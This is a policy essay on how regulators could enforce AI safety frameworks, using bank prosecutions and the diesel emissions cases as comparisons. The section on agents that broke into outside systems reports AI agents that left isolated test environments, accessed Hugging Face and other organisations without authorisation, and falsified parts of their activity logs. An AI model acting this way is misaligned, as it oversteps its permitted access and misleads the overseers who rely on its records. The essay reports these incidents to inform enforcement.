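Developers' safety frameworks became legally binding in California only when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Until then they rested on voluntary promises, including those the major US developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out accusations against four developers by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to these frameworks. Gallagher treats the accusations as signs of the same weakness, but for an enforcer they are four separate disputes.

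In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. The Midas Project said that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that its tests had found no such ability and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

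This accusation comes closest to a breach of law, because SB 53 was in force. The outcome would depend on what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range independence and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks alone.

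OpenAI could have complied. If it thought the safeguards were unnecessary, it could have rewritten the sentence before the release and published its reasons, as SB 53 allows. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

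A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which would mean people had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days. If so, Google's report on it may have come a week late under SB 53. The inference is plausible but unproven, and an enforcer with access to Google's deployment records could check it quickly.

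In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for programming. Gallagher objects that programming models often act on their own, which makes lying more dangerous. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit.

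This is the clearest case of a release contradicting a promise, because the promise included a number. But it happened four months before SB 53 took effect, so California could not fine xAI for it.

Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy committed it to pause development if it could not meet certain safety standards. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the law. That document defines levels of risk but, in Gallagher's account, does not bind the company to particular safeguards at each level. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its voluntary policy.

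Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic about the thinner document, but reports the company's reasons for giving up the pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created great pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

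Nothing in this account breaches SB 53, and an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework it wrote to comply with it.

An enforcer that charged all four developers with breaking their safety frameworks would therefore face one dispute about wording, one about facts, one about conduct that predates the law and one about lawful conduct. Losing on the weakest charges could damage the others. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) describes a similar problem in Europe, where developers still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing. The paper proposes a public list of these decisions, which companies would have to disclose but could still make as they liked.

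### Agents that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed further incidents, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

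The incidents had different causes, and developers were not the only ones responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported cases in which a test setup error gave agents internet access they were not meant to have. In OpenAI's case, an outside testing company made the error. In other tests, agents were allowed online but took unauthorized actions there. In *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*, Cai describes 122 test runs in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave agents internet access, as it normally did. The institute found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's agent and two by OpenAI's.

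A prosecutor would have to decide whether the developer, its contractor or a government laboratory had a duty to prevent each incident, although "developers are losing control of their agents" might be a fair summary of the incidents as a whole.

California's SB 53 seems not to have required OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to report these incidents to the state. At a hearing in August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The incident had caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta either.

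SB 53's other ground for a report, a model deceiving its own developer, may not apply either. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A prosecutor might argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because it covers evaluations designed to provoke deception and OpenAI had set out to measure hacking. Outside investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, but the prosecutor would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

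SB 53 imposes other duties besides reporting. If a developer promised in its framework to keep models contained during internal tests, an escape might break that promise even though nobody had to report it. Constantin reports that the lawyers who doubt the EU's AI Act covers these incidents cite its exemption for research.

It is also hard to establish who else had such incidents. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may also have had them without saying so. Meta's later disclosure supports this. If an enforcer assumes that only the companies that disclosed incidents had them, it will punish the most open companies and teach the others to keep quiet.

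It is also unclear how easily OpenAI could have prevented its incident. The outside investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. It may be that no company can perfectly contain a model that is skilled at hacking, but any company can check whether a test machine has an internet connection and stop a test after a warning sign. An enforcer would need the records from May to know which of these things OpenAI had failed to do.

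### Whether a rule that everyone breaks must be a bad rule

Developers accused of breaking the same rule can argue that the rule itself is at fault. If five expert companies with good lawyers all broke it, perhaps it was impossible to obey, or cost far more than it was worth. This argument deserves consideration because companies know more than legislators about the cost of compliance.

A violation shows only that breaking the rule was worth more to the company than the expected penalty. Suppose a safety test would cost each of five developers $40 million in delay, and the expected penalty for skipping it is $20 million. All five skip it, however much harm the tests would prevent, because that harm falls on other people. Complying would cost $200 million in total, so the rule is a good one if the five tests would prevent $500 million of harm to the public and a bad one if they would prevent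 only $50 million.

How much we can learn about a rule from every company breaking it also depends on whether anyone was enforcing it. Suppose an official initially thinks a rule is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, she sees a 90% chance that every company will break it, whether or not it is enforced. If it is good but nobody enforces it, she puts that chance at 80%. Seeing every company break the unenforced rule should then raise her estimate that it is bad from 50% to only about 53%. If strict enforcement would have reduced the chance of every company breaking a good rule to 10%, seeing them all break it under strict enforcement should raise her estimate to 90%.

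For a year, there was no penalty for breaching the training-data duty, so the leading developers' failure to comply in that year is very weak evidence against the duty. Their partial compliance since then is evidence against the claim that compliance was impossible.

The better arguments against the training-data rule suggest that it demands too little. Maynard notes that SmolLM3, a small open model, and Gemini 3 Pro both fall in the top size band for text, which is more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A copyright holder learns almost nothing from knowing the band.

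SB 53's reporting rule has the opposite problem to the one the defendants describe. Developers could have fully complied with it without telling the state that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. Counting how many companies broke the rule would therefore make it look effective.

### Telling infeasibility, ambiguity and evasion apart

A company that broke a rule may have been unable to obey it, may have misunderstood it, or may have hoped to get away with it. In all three cases, the company will probably claim that it couldn't comply or didn't understand. The enforcer can distinguish these cases by comparing the company with others, reading records made before anyone complained, and watching what the company does after the enforcer clarifies the rule.

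| Evidence | Compliance was infeasible | The rule was ambiguous | The company evaded the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies | Even those that tried hard failed | Some chose a stricter reading at their own expense | Similar companies complied |
| Records from before the complaint | Failed attempts, requests for more time | Real disagreement among lawyers, questions to the regulator | Discussion of the chance of being caught |
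| After a written clarification | The same failure continues | The company complies quickly | The company finds a new excuse |

The dates of the records matter because a developer can invent an ambiguity after the fact. OpenAI's explanation of its framework appeared in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The defense is strong if earlier emails show that staff had always read the framework that way, but weak if they show that staff first adopted that reading when the safeguards threatened to delay the launch.

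Behavior that changes when someone is checking is another sign of evasion, as on-road emissions tests revealed in the car industry. An AI developer might run a full set of safety tests on the models it sends to government evaluators and a shortened set on the rest. A company that couldn't run the full tests would fall short on both groups of models.

A written clarification requires the fewest resources of these methods. The AI Office could tell every developer which websites to list and give them 60 days to do it. Companies might learn to wait for such a letter before they obey any rule, so the office would have to keep its right to fine them for the earlier breach. It would also need to base the deadline on the work involved. Naming a version of Common Crawl might take a day, while reconstructing the origins of data bought five years ago might take months.

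One document can contain all three problems. A developer might be unable to trace some of its oldest data, have misunderstood which websites to list, and have left out its crawler's name so that publishers couldn't block it. The AI Office could accept an explanation for the old data, clarify the rule on websites, and still fine the developer for hiding the crawler's name.

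## Judging whether a severe penalty would do too much harm

After an enforcer proves a breach, the company may argue that a severe penalty would hurt people who did nothing wrong. Almost any penalty large enough to matter does some collateral harm to customers, workers, other firms or the state. The enforcer has to find out how much harm the penalty would do and whether a different sanction would avoid it. Large banks have made this argument to US prosecutors for years. Prosecutors accepted it in some cases and went ahead despite it in others, so we can compare the harm people feared with what happened.

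### Arthur Andersen and HSBC

In 2002 Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, and its major client Enron, an energy company, had just collapsed in a fraud scandal. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, recounts that prosecutors investigated the firm for destroying Enron documents and charged it with obstructing justice when plea talks broke down. A jury convicted it in June, and by August it had closed in the United States. In 2005, too late to save the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the judge's instructions had let the jury convict on almost no proof of guilty intent, according to the Cato Institute's *Has Pendulum Swung Too Far*.

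Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* says that for years after Arthur Andersen's prosecution, defense lawyers argued that thousands of innocent employees had lost their jobs and that the government should rarely, if ever, charge a company with a crime.

Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence for that lesson than it looks. An accounting firm needs people to trust it when it says a client's books are honest, and Andersen had approved Enron's. Clients began leaving before the trial, so the firm would have lost much of its business even without criminal charges. A conviction also threatened its right to audit public companies, which was most of its work. Few other businesses depend so completely on a license that a conviction can take away.

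Ten years later, prosecutors had to decide what to do about HSBC, a London-based bank that had let Mexican and Colombian drug cartels launder at least $881 million through its American branch. The bank had also disguised payments for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under US sanctions. In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.92 billion, which one analyst put at five weeks of its income. The payment was part of a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges and later drop them if the company meets set conditions.

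In March 2013 Eric Holder, the attorney general, told the Senate that some banks had become so large that "it does become difficult for us to prosecute them". He said a criminal charge might damage the national economy or even the world's. After much criticism, he told the House in May that he had been misunderstood and that "banks are not too big to jail".

*Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, reconstructs the HSBC decision from internal Treasury emails. In September 2012, the Justice Department's money-laundering section recommended asking the bank to plead guilty. On September 10, Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, wrote to the chairman of the Federal Reserve that prosecuting such a bank could spread financial trouble across Europe and Asia. The next day, British regulators told American officials that even a threat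 to HSBC's US banking charter could cause a global disaster. On November 7, Holder joined a meeting with the bank's executives, and the department offered them the deferred agreement.

The staff concluded that Holder and his colleagues had overruled the section out of fear for the financial system. The staff were Republicans writing about a Democratic administration, the committee never officially adopted their report, and the Justice Department had withheld its records. The emails do show that senior officials asked about the consequences of a conviction and then stopped insisting on one, but what else they considered is unknown.

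The emails are more useful for tracing where the prediction of disaster came from. Osborne and the British regulators knew HSBC well, but they had a reason to protect a British bank. In his letter, Osborne complained that American settlements treated British banks unfairly. When the Justice Department asked the US Treasury for its view, the Treasury replied that it could not offer "any meaningful assessment".

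A conviction alone would not have closed HSBC. It would have required the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks in the US, to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the bank's charter. The feared crisis therefore depended on the Comptroller, who could have made that decision in advance. The British regulators asked that every agency have contingency plans ready before any plea, but they did not argue outright against a prosecution.

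### The guilty pleas of 2014 and 2015

Prosecutors soon tried something close to that. In May 2014 Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans file false tax returns and agreed to pay $2.6 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Credit Suisse Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Aid and Assist U.S. Taxpayers*. The Inquirer's *Swiss bank guilty on US felony charge, fined $2.6B* reported that the deal let the bank keep operating in the US without fear of losing its license. The bank stayed open and collapsed only in 2023, after years of later losses and scandals.

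A year later, five banks pleaded guilty on the same day. Traders at four of them had used a private chat room to manipulate the exchange rate between the dollar and the euro. The fifth, UBS, had promised in a 2012 settlement over rigged interest rates to commit no more crimes. Prosecutors decided that its currency trading had broken that promise, so it pleaded guilty to the earlier offense. Each bank accepted three years of probation, according to the Justice Department's *Five Major Banks Agree to Parent-Level Guilty Pleas*. The five paid nearly $9 billion in criminal penalties and regulators' fines for their conduct in the currency market.

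None of the banks closed. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Six Banks to Pay $5.8B* reported that shares in UBS, Barclays and RBS rose between 1.9% and 3.9%, and that JPMorgan and Citigroup said they expected no material effect on their operations.

They could be confident partly because regulators had removed other consequences of the pleas. Under US securities law, a company with a conviction of this kind automatically loses certain privileges unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, grants a waiver. *Dissenting Statement Regarding Certain Waivers Granted by the Commission* (Stein, 2015) lists the waivers that Stein's fellow commissioners granted.

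| Bank | Criminal penalty ($ million) | Raising money from the public quickly | Legal protection for forecasts | Raising money through private offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | 925 | Waiver | – | – |
| Barclays | 710 | Waiver | Waiver | Waiver |
| JPMorgan | 550 | Waiver | Waiver | – |
| RBS | 395 | Waiver | – | – |
| UBS | 203 | Waiver | Waiver | Waiver |

A bank marked with a dash may still have kept the privilege. Another regulator had decided in November 2014 that the banking businesses of Citigroup, JPMorgan and RBS should be exempt from the ban on private offerings. Four of the five banks also kept managing pension funds under separate waivers, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Will Convicted Banks Get Reprieve* notes.

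Stein thought the waivers had made criminal convictions of banks "largely symbolic". She counted at least 23 waivers of the first kind for these five banks in nine years. UBS had received one in 2013 on condition that it obey the judgment in the interest-rate case, and it got a new waiver after breaking that condition.

Mary Jo White, who chaired the SEC, had defended the practice two months before the pleas. LexBlog's *SEC Chair White Provides Views on Disqualifications and Waivers* (2015) reports her view that disqualification is not a tool for punishing or deterring misconduct, and that the SEC should waive it when the facts don't warrant it. That is a reasonable account of what the rules are for, because a bank whose currency trader cheats customers won't necessarily lie to people who buy its shares.

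But companies care about disqualification whatever its purpose. It often matters more to them than the sanction itself, according to *Reforming the SEC's Waiver Process to Support Efficient and Fair Markets* (2025), a statement from SIFMA, the securities industry's lobby group. A bank that expects a waiver will therefore ignore much of the statutory threat.

Smaller firms have less reason to expect leniency. Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018) examined 565 SEC settlements since 2008 that closed a firm or took away its trading privileges, and nearly all involved smaller firms. Law professor Urska Velikonja found that large firms received 82% of 201 waivers between July 2003 and December 2014. An article in American Banker objected that nobody knew how many waivers each group had requested. If large firms made 82% of the requests, her figure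 would not show favoritism.

After the 2015 pleas, a large bank had more reason to expect prosecutors to demand a conviction and a fine in the hundreds of millions. It also had more reason to expect regulators to protect its ability to do business, even if it had broken its last promise. Nobody learned whether a bank could survive a conviction without waivers, because the SEC never refused all of them. Stein's statement does describe a partial test, in which Citigroup lost its right to raise money quickly between 2010 and 2013 over unrelated misconduct and stayed in business.

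### What happened to other convicted companies

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, was the first to check systematically what happens to companies after a conviction. He looked at the publicly traded companies in law professor Brandon Garrett's database that were convicted between 2001 and 2010, and found none that failed because of a conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from his draft. Of 51 companies, 36 were still in business under the same name and on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or been bought on favorable terms, and four had failed for unrelated reasons.

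The 51 companies aren't a random sample. Prosecutors often gave deferred prosecution agreements to the companies they thought most fragile, which kept those companies out of the sample. Andersen is also missing, because it was a partnership with no shares to trade. Even in a random sample of 51, finding no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Markoff accepted that a conviction puts some companies at risk. He proposed that prosecutors reserve deferred prosecution agreements for cases where a conviction would threaten the company's core business. Andersen would have qualified for one, but a carmaker charged with a customs offense would not.

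We can't learn much about giant banks from his sample, because prosecutors had hardly ever convicted one. In *The Rise of Bank Prosecutions*, Garrett (2016) found only four bank convictions between 2001 and 2012. The number of banks settling criminal cases jumped to 80 in 2015, but most were Swiss banks in a one-time program that let them avoid prosecution by disclosing American tax evaders.

Garrett collected his data by hand from court records and settlements. Most of the penalties were too small to test the claim that severe penalties cause collateral harm. For public companies prosecuted between 2001 and 2012, the average fine was 0.04% of the company's market value, or $40 million for a company worth $100 billion. A few huge cases account for most of the growth in total penalties. In the largest, the French bank BNP Paribas paid almost $9 billion to prosecutors and regulators and stayed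 open. So the data are good evidence that small fines are safe, but they include only a few examples of a large bank surviving a very large fine.

Garrett also found reason to doubt that sparing the banks had reformed them. Several years into HSBC's five-year agreement, its outside monitor reported that the bank's compliance was still far from adequate and that some staff had resisted the changes. UBS made five criminal settlements in seven years. Prosecuting the responsible employees would have done customers almost no harm, but prosecutors charged individuals alongside only 23 of 66 agreements with financial institutions between 2001 and 2014.

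Enforcement then weakened. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, compared the last 20 months of the Obama administration with the first 20 of the Trump administration. Total corporate penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion, and the number of financial institutions prosecuted fell from 71 to 17. The Swiss program probably exaggerates the drop in prosecutions, and one very large case can shift the penalty total. Garrett nevertheless found that changes in policy and practice had softened enforcement. Punishing banks had not become more dangerous in the meantime, so a company that hears officials cite collateral harm has reason to wonder whether they simply don't want to bring the case.

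### The case for sparing AI developers

Frontier developers can argue more strongly than most of the companies Markoff studied that a severe penalty would do too much harm. Businesses and public bodies depend on a few models, and if every developer broke the same rule, they can't switch to a supplier that complied. Investors have paid for data centers on the expectation that demand for AI will keep growing, so a sudden ban could also hurt lenders, builders and chipmakers. A developer that stops for a year may never recover a lead over foreign rivals, because AI changes faster than an industry like banking, where a company can spend a year under investigation and return to much the same market.

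Each part of this plea applies only to some sanctions. A fine doesn't take a model away from anyone, and breaking the safety duties in the AI laws doesn't lead to a criminal conviction. Andersen was criminally prosecuted, so its case is weak evidence for a developer resisting a civil fine. Even *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, which calls that prosecution misguided, argues that strict civil sanctions can do far less damage to innocent people than prosecuting a company.

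Customers' dependence is a serious objection to withdrawing a model, but how serious depends on the model. Developers now sell several models at once, so a customer who lost one could often use another. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a short time. Developers also retire old models, so many customers have had to switch before. The customers most at risk have tested and approved a single model for a delicate task, such as checking prescriptions, and would have to repeat the tests on a new one. An enforcer can ask how many such customers there are and how they managed when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

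The argument from investment is weaker. Investors are supposed to lose money when their company breaks the law, since otherwise they have no reason to care whether it does. Only damage that spreads to other companies counts as collateral harm. Even the EU's maximum fine, €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, is well below what several banks have paid without causing a crisis. A fine of the same share of turnover could still hurt a young developer that needed new investors that year, but the enforcer could check this in the company's accounts.

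The argument about foreign rivals deserves the most care, because in December 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones. A year's halt to all American development could therefore eliminate the American lead, and a halt of a few weeks would noticeably shorten it.

Penalizing one developer would usually reduce a country's lead much less than penalizing all of them, because a country's lead is the lead of its best developer. Suppose the best American developer is eight months ahead of its Chinese rivals and the second best is seven months ahead. If the government closed the best one, the American lead would shrink by one month at first. It might shrink further over time because the remaining developers would face less competition, although they could hire the closed company's researchers.

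The harm also depends on what the developer has to stop doing. An order to stop training affects America's lead over China directly, while an order to stop selling a model affects it mainly by reducing revenue, because the developer can still train the next one. Customers who lose access to American models might also switch to Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download and run. That would reduce the harm to customers but add to the strategic harm.

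Some of the delay that follows enforcement comes from the law itself, not the punishment. If a law requires a six-week safety test, a developer that finally runs the test loses six weeks, a delay legislators presumably accepted when they passed the law. They can change the law if they now think the delay is too long, but an enforcer that quietly stops applying it makes that decision for them.

The plea also depends on who is enforcing. The European Commission has little reason to protect America's lead, but it has to consider the European hospitals and companies that use American models. A US attorney general may hear the argument about China from the federal government, much as the Justice Department heard warnings from British officials about HSBC. In both cases, the officials giving the warning may be right and still have an interest in the outcome.

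### Five questions to ask about the harm

The enforcer can test a company's claim that a penalty would do too much harm by asking what harm the company predicts, which sanction would cause it, how long it would last, who could take the company's place, and who supplied the estimate. In HSBC's case, the bank's home government warned of a financial crisis. The predicted cause was the loss of a charter, which a conviction allowed but didn't require. Here are the same questions for two sanctions an AI regulator might consider.

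| Question | One-month halt on one model | Ban on a whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm? | Interrupted services and the cost of switching | The same for all its customers, plus lost jobs, investment and competition |
| From which sanction? | An order to stop offering that model, with research and other models unaffected | An order covering every model it sells |
| For how long? | A month at most for the interruption, and less for customers who switch | Until rivals can absorb the customers; permanently for competition |
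| Who could take its place? | The developer's other models, and rivals' | Only rivals, if they have enough computing power |
| Who should estimate it? | Customers, checked against records of past outages | Independent experts with access to rivals' capacity and customers' contracts |

Suppose the model has 10,000 business customers, and each loses $1,000 for every day without a substitute. The developer warns that a 30-day halt would cost its customers $300 million. That is true only if nobody switches. If 9,000 of them can switch in a day and the other 1,000 need three weeks, the first group loses $9 million and the second $21 million, or $30 million in total. If the enforcer gives three weeks' notice, the slower customers can prepare in advance and also switch in a day. The total loss then falls to about $10 million, plus the cost of the extra work.

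The enforcer should exempt uses where even a day's interruption could injure someone, then compare the remaining harm from a halt with the danger of leaving the model on the market. If the developer skipped a safety test, leaving the model available could do much more than $10 million in harm. A halt would not reduce that danger if customers moved to a rival that skipped the same test, although it might still deter the next breach. If the breach is a missing document, the model is no more dangerous than before, so deterrence alone has to justify the harm from the halt.

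A ban on a whole company is much harder to justify than a ban on one model. Customers couldn't switch to the company's other models, so its rivals would have to take them all on at once. The enforcer shouldn't rely on the rivals' word that they can cope, because they would gain the customers and might exaggerate. Each ban would also make the next one more harmful, because fewer rivals would be left to take on the customers. If a court overturned the ban three years later, it couldn't restore the developer, just as the Supreme Court couldn't restore Arthur Andersen by overturning its conviction. So before banning a company, the enforcer would need strong evidence that the company was dangerous and that no fine, supervision or temporary halt would remove the danger.

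## Finding an enforcer with the power and the will to act

A company that sells in many places answers to many enforcers, and some depend on it much less than others do. British officials, for example, could warn American prosecutors about HSBC but couldn't stop them from charging the bank.

A government is badly placed to punish an industry that employs its voters, pays it taxes and supplies its army, because most of the collateral harm from a severe penalty falls on its own country. A foreign government whose citizens only buy the product has less to lose, and a private plaintiff has even less.

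Suppose a company thinks its home government has a 10% chance of punishing a breach, and each of three other enforcers has a 30% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the four acts is 69%. Real enforcers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Each can usually punish only what happened in its own territory, and a foreign government may be harsh for a bad reason, such as helping a local rival.

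The diesel scandal is a good test of these ideas because the same companies sold similar cars on both sides of the Atlantic. Nearly all of the cars were in Europe, but Volkswagen paid most of its penalties and compensation in the United States.

### How American regulators caught Volkswagen

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to test diesel cars on American roads. Regulators normally tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, where the driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them in cities, on highways and up hills.

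They reported in 2014 that, on the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both cars had passed laboratory tests. A BMW X5 mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so Volkswagen could hardly argue that diesel cars were unable to meet it.

California's air regulator asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars to update their software, but when the regulator retested them, their emissions were still too high. California and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed a defeat device, software that recognized the laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and made the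 emission controls work less well outside it. The EPA published its accusation on September 18.

The regulators got this confession before fining anyone. Refusing to approve a new model didn't take cars away from existing customers, and Volkswagen lost more sales the longer it went without a convincing answer.

Volkswagen put the software in 11 million vehicles and has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB. Most of that money went to the United States, which had only about 590,000 of the cars, or 5%. In 2016 the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion there to buy back or repair cars, compensate owners and fund cleaner transport. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American courts also sent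 two of its employees to prison.

The authorities then pursued other manufacturers. They accused Fiat Chrysler of hiding at least eight pieces of software that changed how its emission controls worked. The company settled the civil case in 2019, and its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million more. Daimler, which made Mercedes cars, settled in 2020. Cummins, an American company that made pickup truck engines, settled in 2024. The table gives rounded figures for the civil penalties, excluding repairs, compensation and criminal fines.

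| Company | Vehicles in the US case | Civil penalty ($ million) | Penalty per vehicle ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 590,000 | 1,450 | 2,500 |
| Fiat Chrysler | 100,000 | 305 | 3,000 |
| Daimler | 250,000 | 875 | 3,500 |
| Cummins | 960,000 | 1,675 | 1,700 |

### How European governments treated many more cars

Diesels made up about half of new car sales in Western Europe, so its governments had a much larger problem. After Volkswagen's confession, several of them ran their own road tests. Britain's transport department tested 37 popular diesel models, and every one emitted more nitrogen oxides on the road than the laboratory limit allowed. The department found test-recognition software like Volkswagen's only in cars from the Volkswagen group.

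Many other manufacturers had designed their emission controls to work less hard in cold or hot weather, which they said protected the engine. Their engineers could at least offer this as an innocent reason for software that measured the temperature, while Volkswagen's engineers had no such reason for software that detected laboratory tests.

Germany's motor authority relied on recalls and software updates. Some were mandatory and some voluntary, according to Blackstone Chambers, a group of London barristers. An update reduces future pollution, but the company keeps whatever it earned from selling the car.

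German prosecutors went further. By the end of 2019 they had fined Volkswagen €1 billion, Daimler €870 million, Audi €800 million and Porsche €535 million. In 2025, almost ten years after the confession, a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. In France, investigating judges placed Renault, Peugeot, Citroën and Volkswagen under formal investigation in 2021 on suspicion of deceiving buyers. That step requires serious evidence but is not a conviction.

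### The English judgment of July 2026

Car owners brought some of the largest private cases in England. The Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation* notes that Volkswagen settled with one group in 2022. About 1.6 million owners then sued other manufacturers. Their allegation covered almost every diesel vehicle built to the European standards that applied from about 2009 to 2016, according to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026). If they were right, nearly the whole industry had broken the same rule.

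The High Court examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan. On July 10, 2026, Judge Sara Cockerill rejected most of the allegations. According to the court's summary of her ruling, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet the laboratory limits outside the laboratory test. High emissions on the road were therefore not a breach in themselves.

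The owners had to prove that a car contained a defeat device, and Cockerill defined that term narrowly. The device must sense something about the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than on the road. Under this definition, software that turns down the controls in cold weather to protect the engine isn't a defeat device, even if the car pollutes more all winter.

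Cockerill dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) says she upheld one against Mercedes, over a device the company had removed with a free update in 2015, and one against Peugeot-Citroën, over fuel injection in some older cars. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the owners, says both devices recognized the test the way Volkswagen's had. But Cockerill was not persuaded that the Mercedes device had changed the sample car's emissions in practice.

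She also considered what would follow if a higher court adopted a broader definition. Each lead manufacturer would then have had at least one defeat device, but most of the allegations would still have failed, often because the owners had not proved that the software made the controls less effective. The High Court said that analyzing the software would usually not be enough without test data, and that the test data were hard to interpret.

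*Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the ruling also applies to about 800,000 similar claims against other carmakers. An enforcer that hopes to change an industry with one test case runs the same risk, because a loss can protect companies that weren't part of the case.

In October Cockerill refused the owners permission to appeal, and Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026) says they would have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) says their lawyers intend to do so.

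### Why the United States punished more severely

Many people think European governments protected their own carmakers, and there is good evidence for this. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of Volkswagen's votes, and the French state owned about 15% of Renault. In 2016 German officials accused Fiat of turning down its emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the laboratory test. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the accusation, and under the rules at the time Germany could not order Fiat to recall them.

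Protection is only part of the explanation. German prosecutors collected about €3.2 billion from German carmakers, and French judges investigated two large French manufacturers. Prosecutors and judges seem to have been more willing to act than the ministries that worked with the industry every day. But they acted late, after the American case had done most of the damage to the industry's reputation.

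Cummins, an American company, paid the largest civil penalty in the table, which we would not expect if American authorities had been attacking foreign rivals. It paid less per vehicle than the others, but the government alleged that about a third of its engines contained only undisclosed software, not defeat devices. The EPA had also acted against truck-engine makers in 1998, and most of them were American. The EPA did have an easier choice than European governments in one respect, because diesel cars were a tiny part of the American market and few voters owned one.

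European authorities also had weaker legal powers. The EPA could seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars in its first accusation against Volkswagen. When German prosecutors took €1 billion from the company, only €5 million was a fine, the most the law allowed. The rest was confiscated profit. The European Commission could not fine carmakers or order recalls itself until 2020.

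American law also made the cases easier to prove. A manufacturer had to tell the EPA about any software that weakened the emission controls in normal driving, and hiding it was a violation whatever the software was for. Europe did not add a similar duty until 2016.

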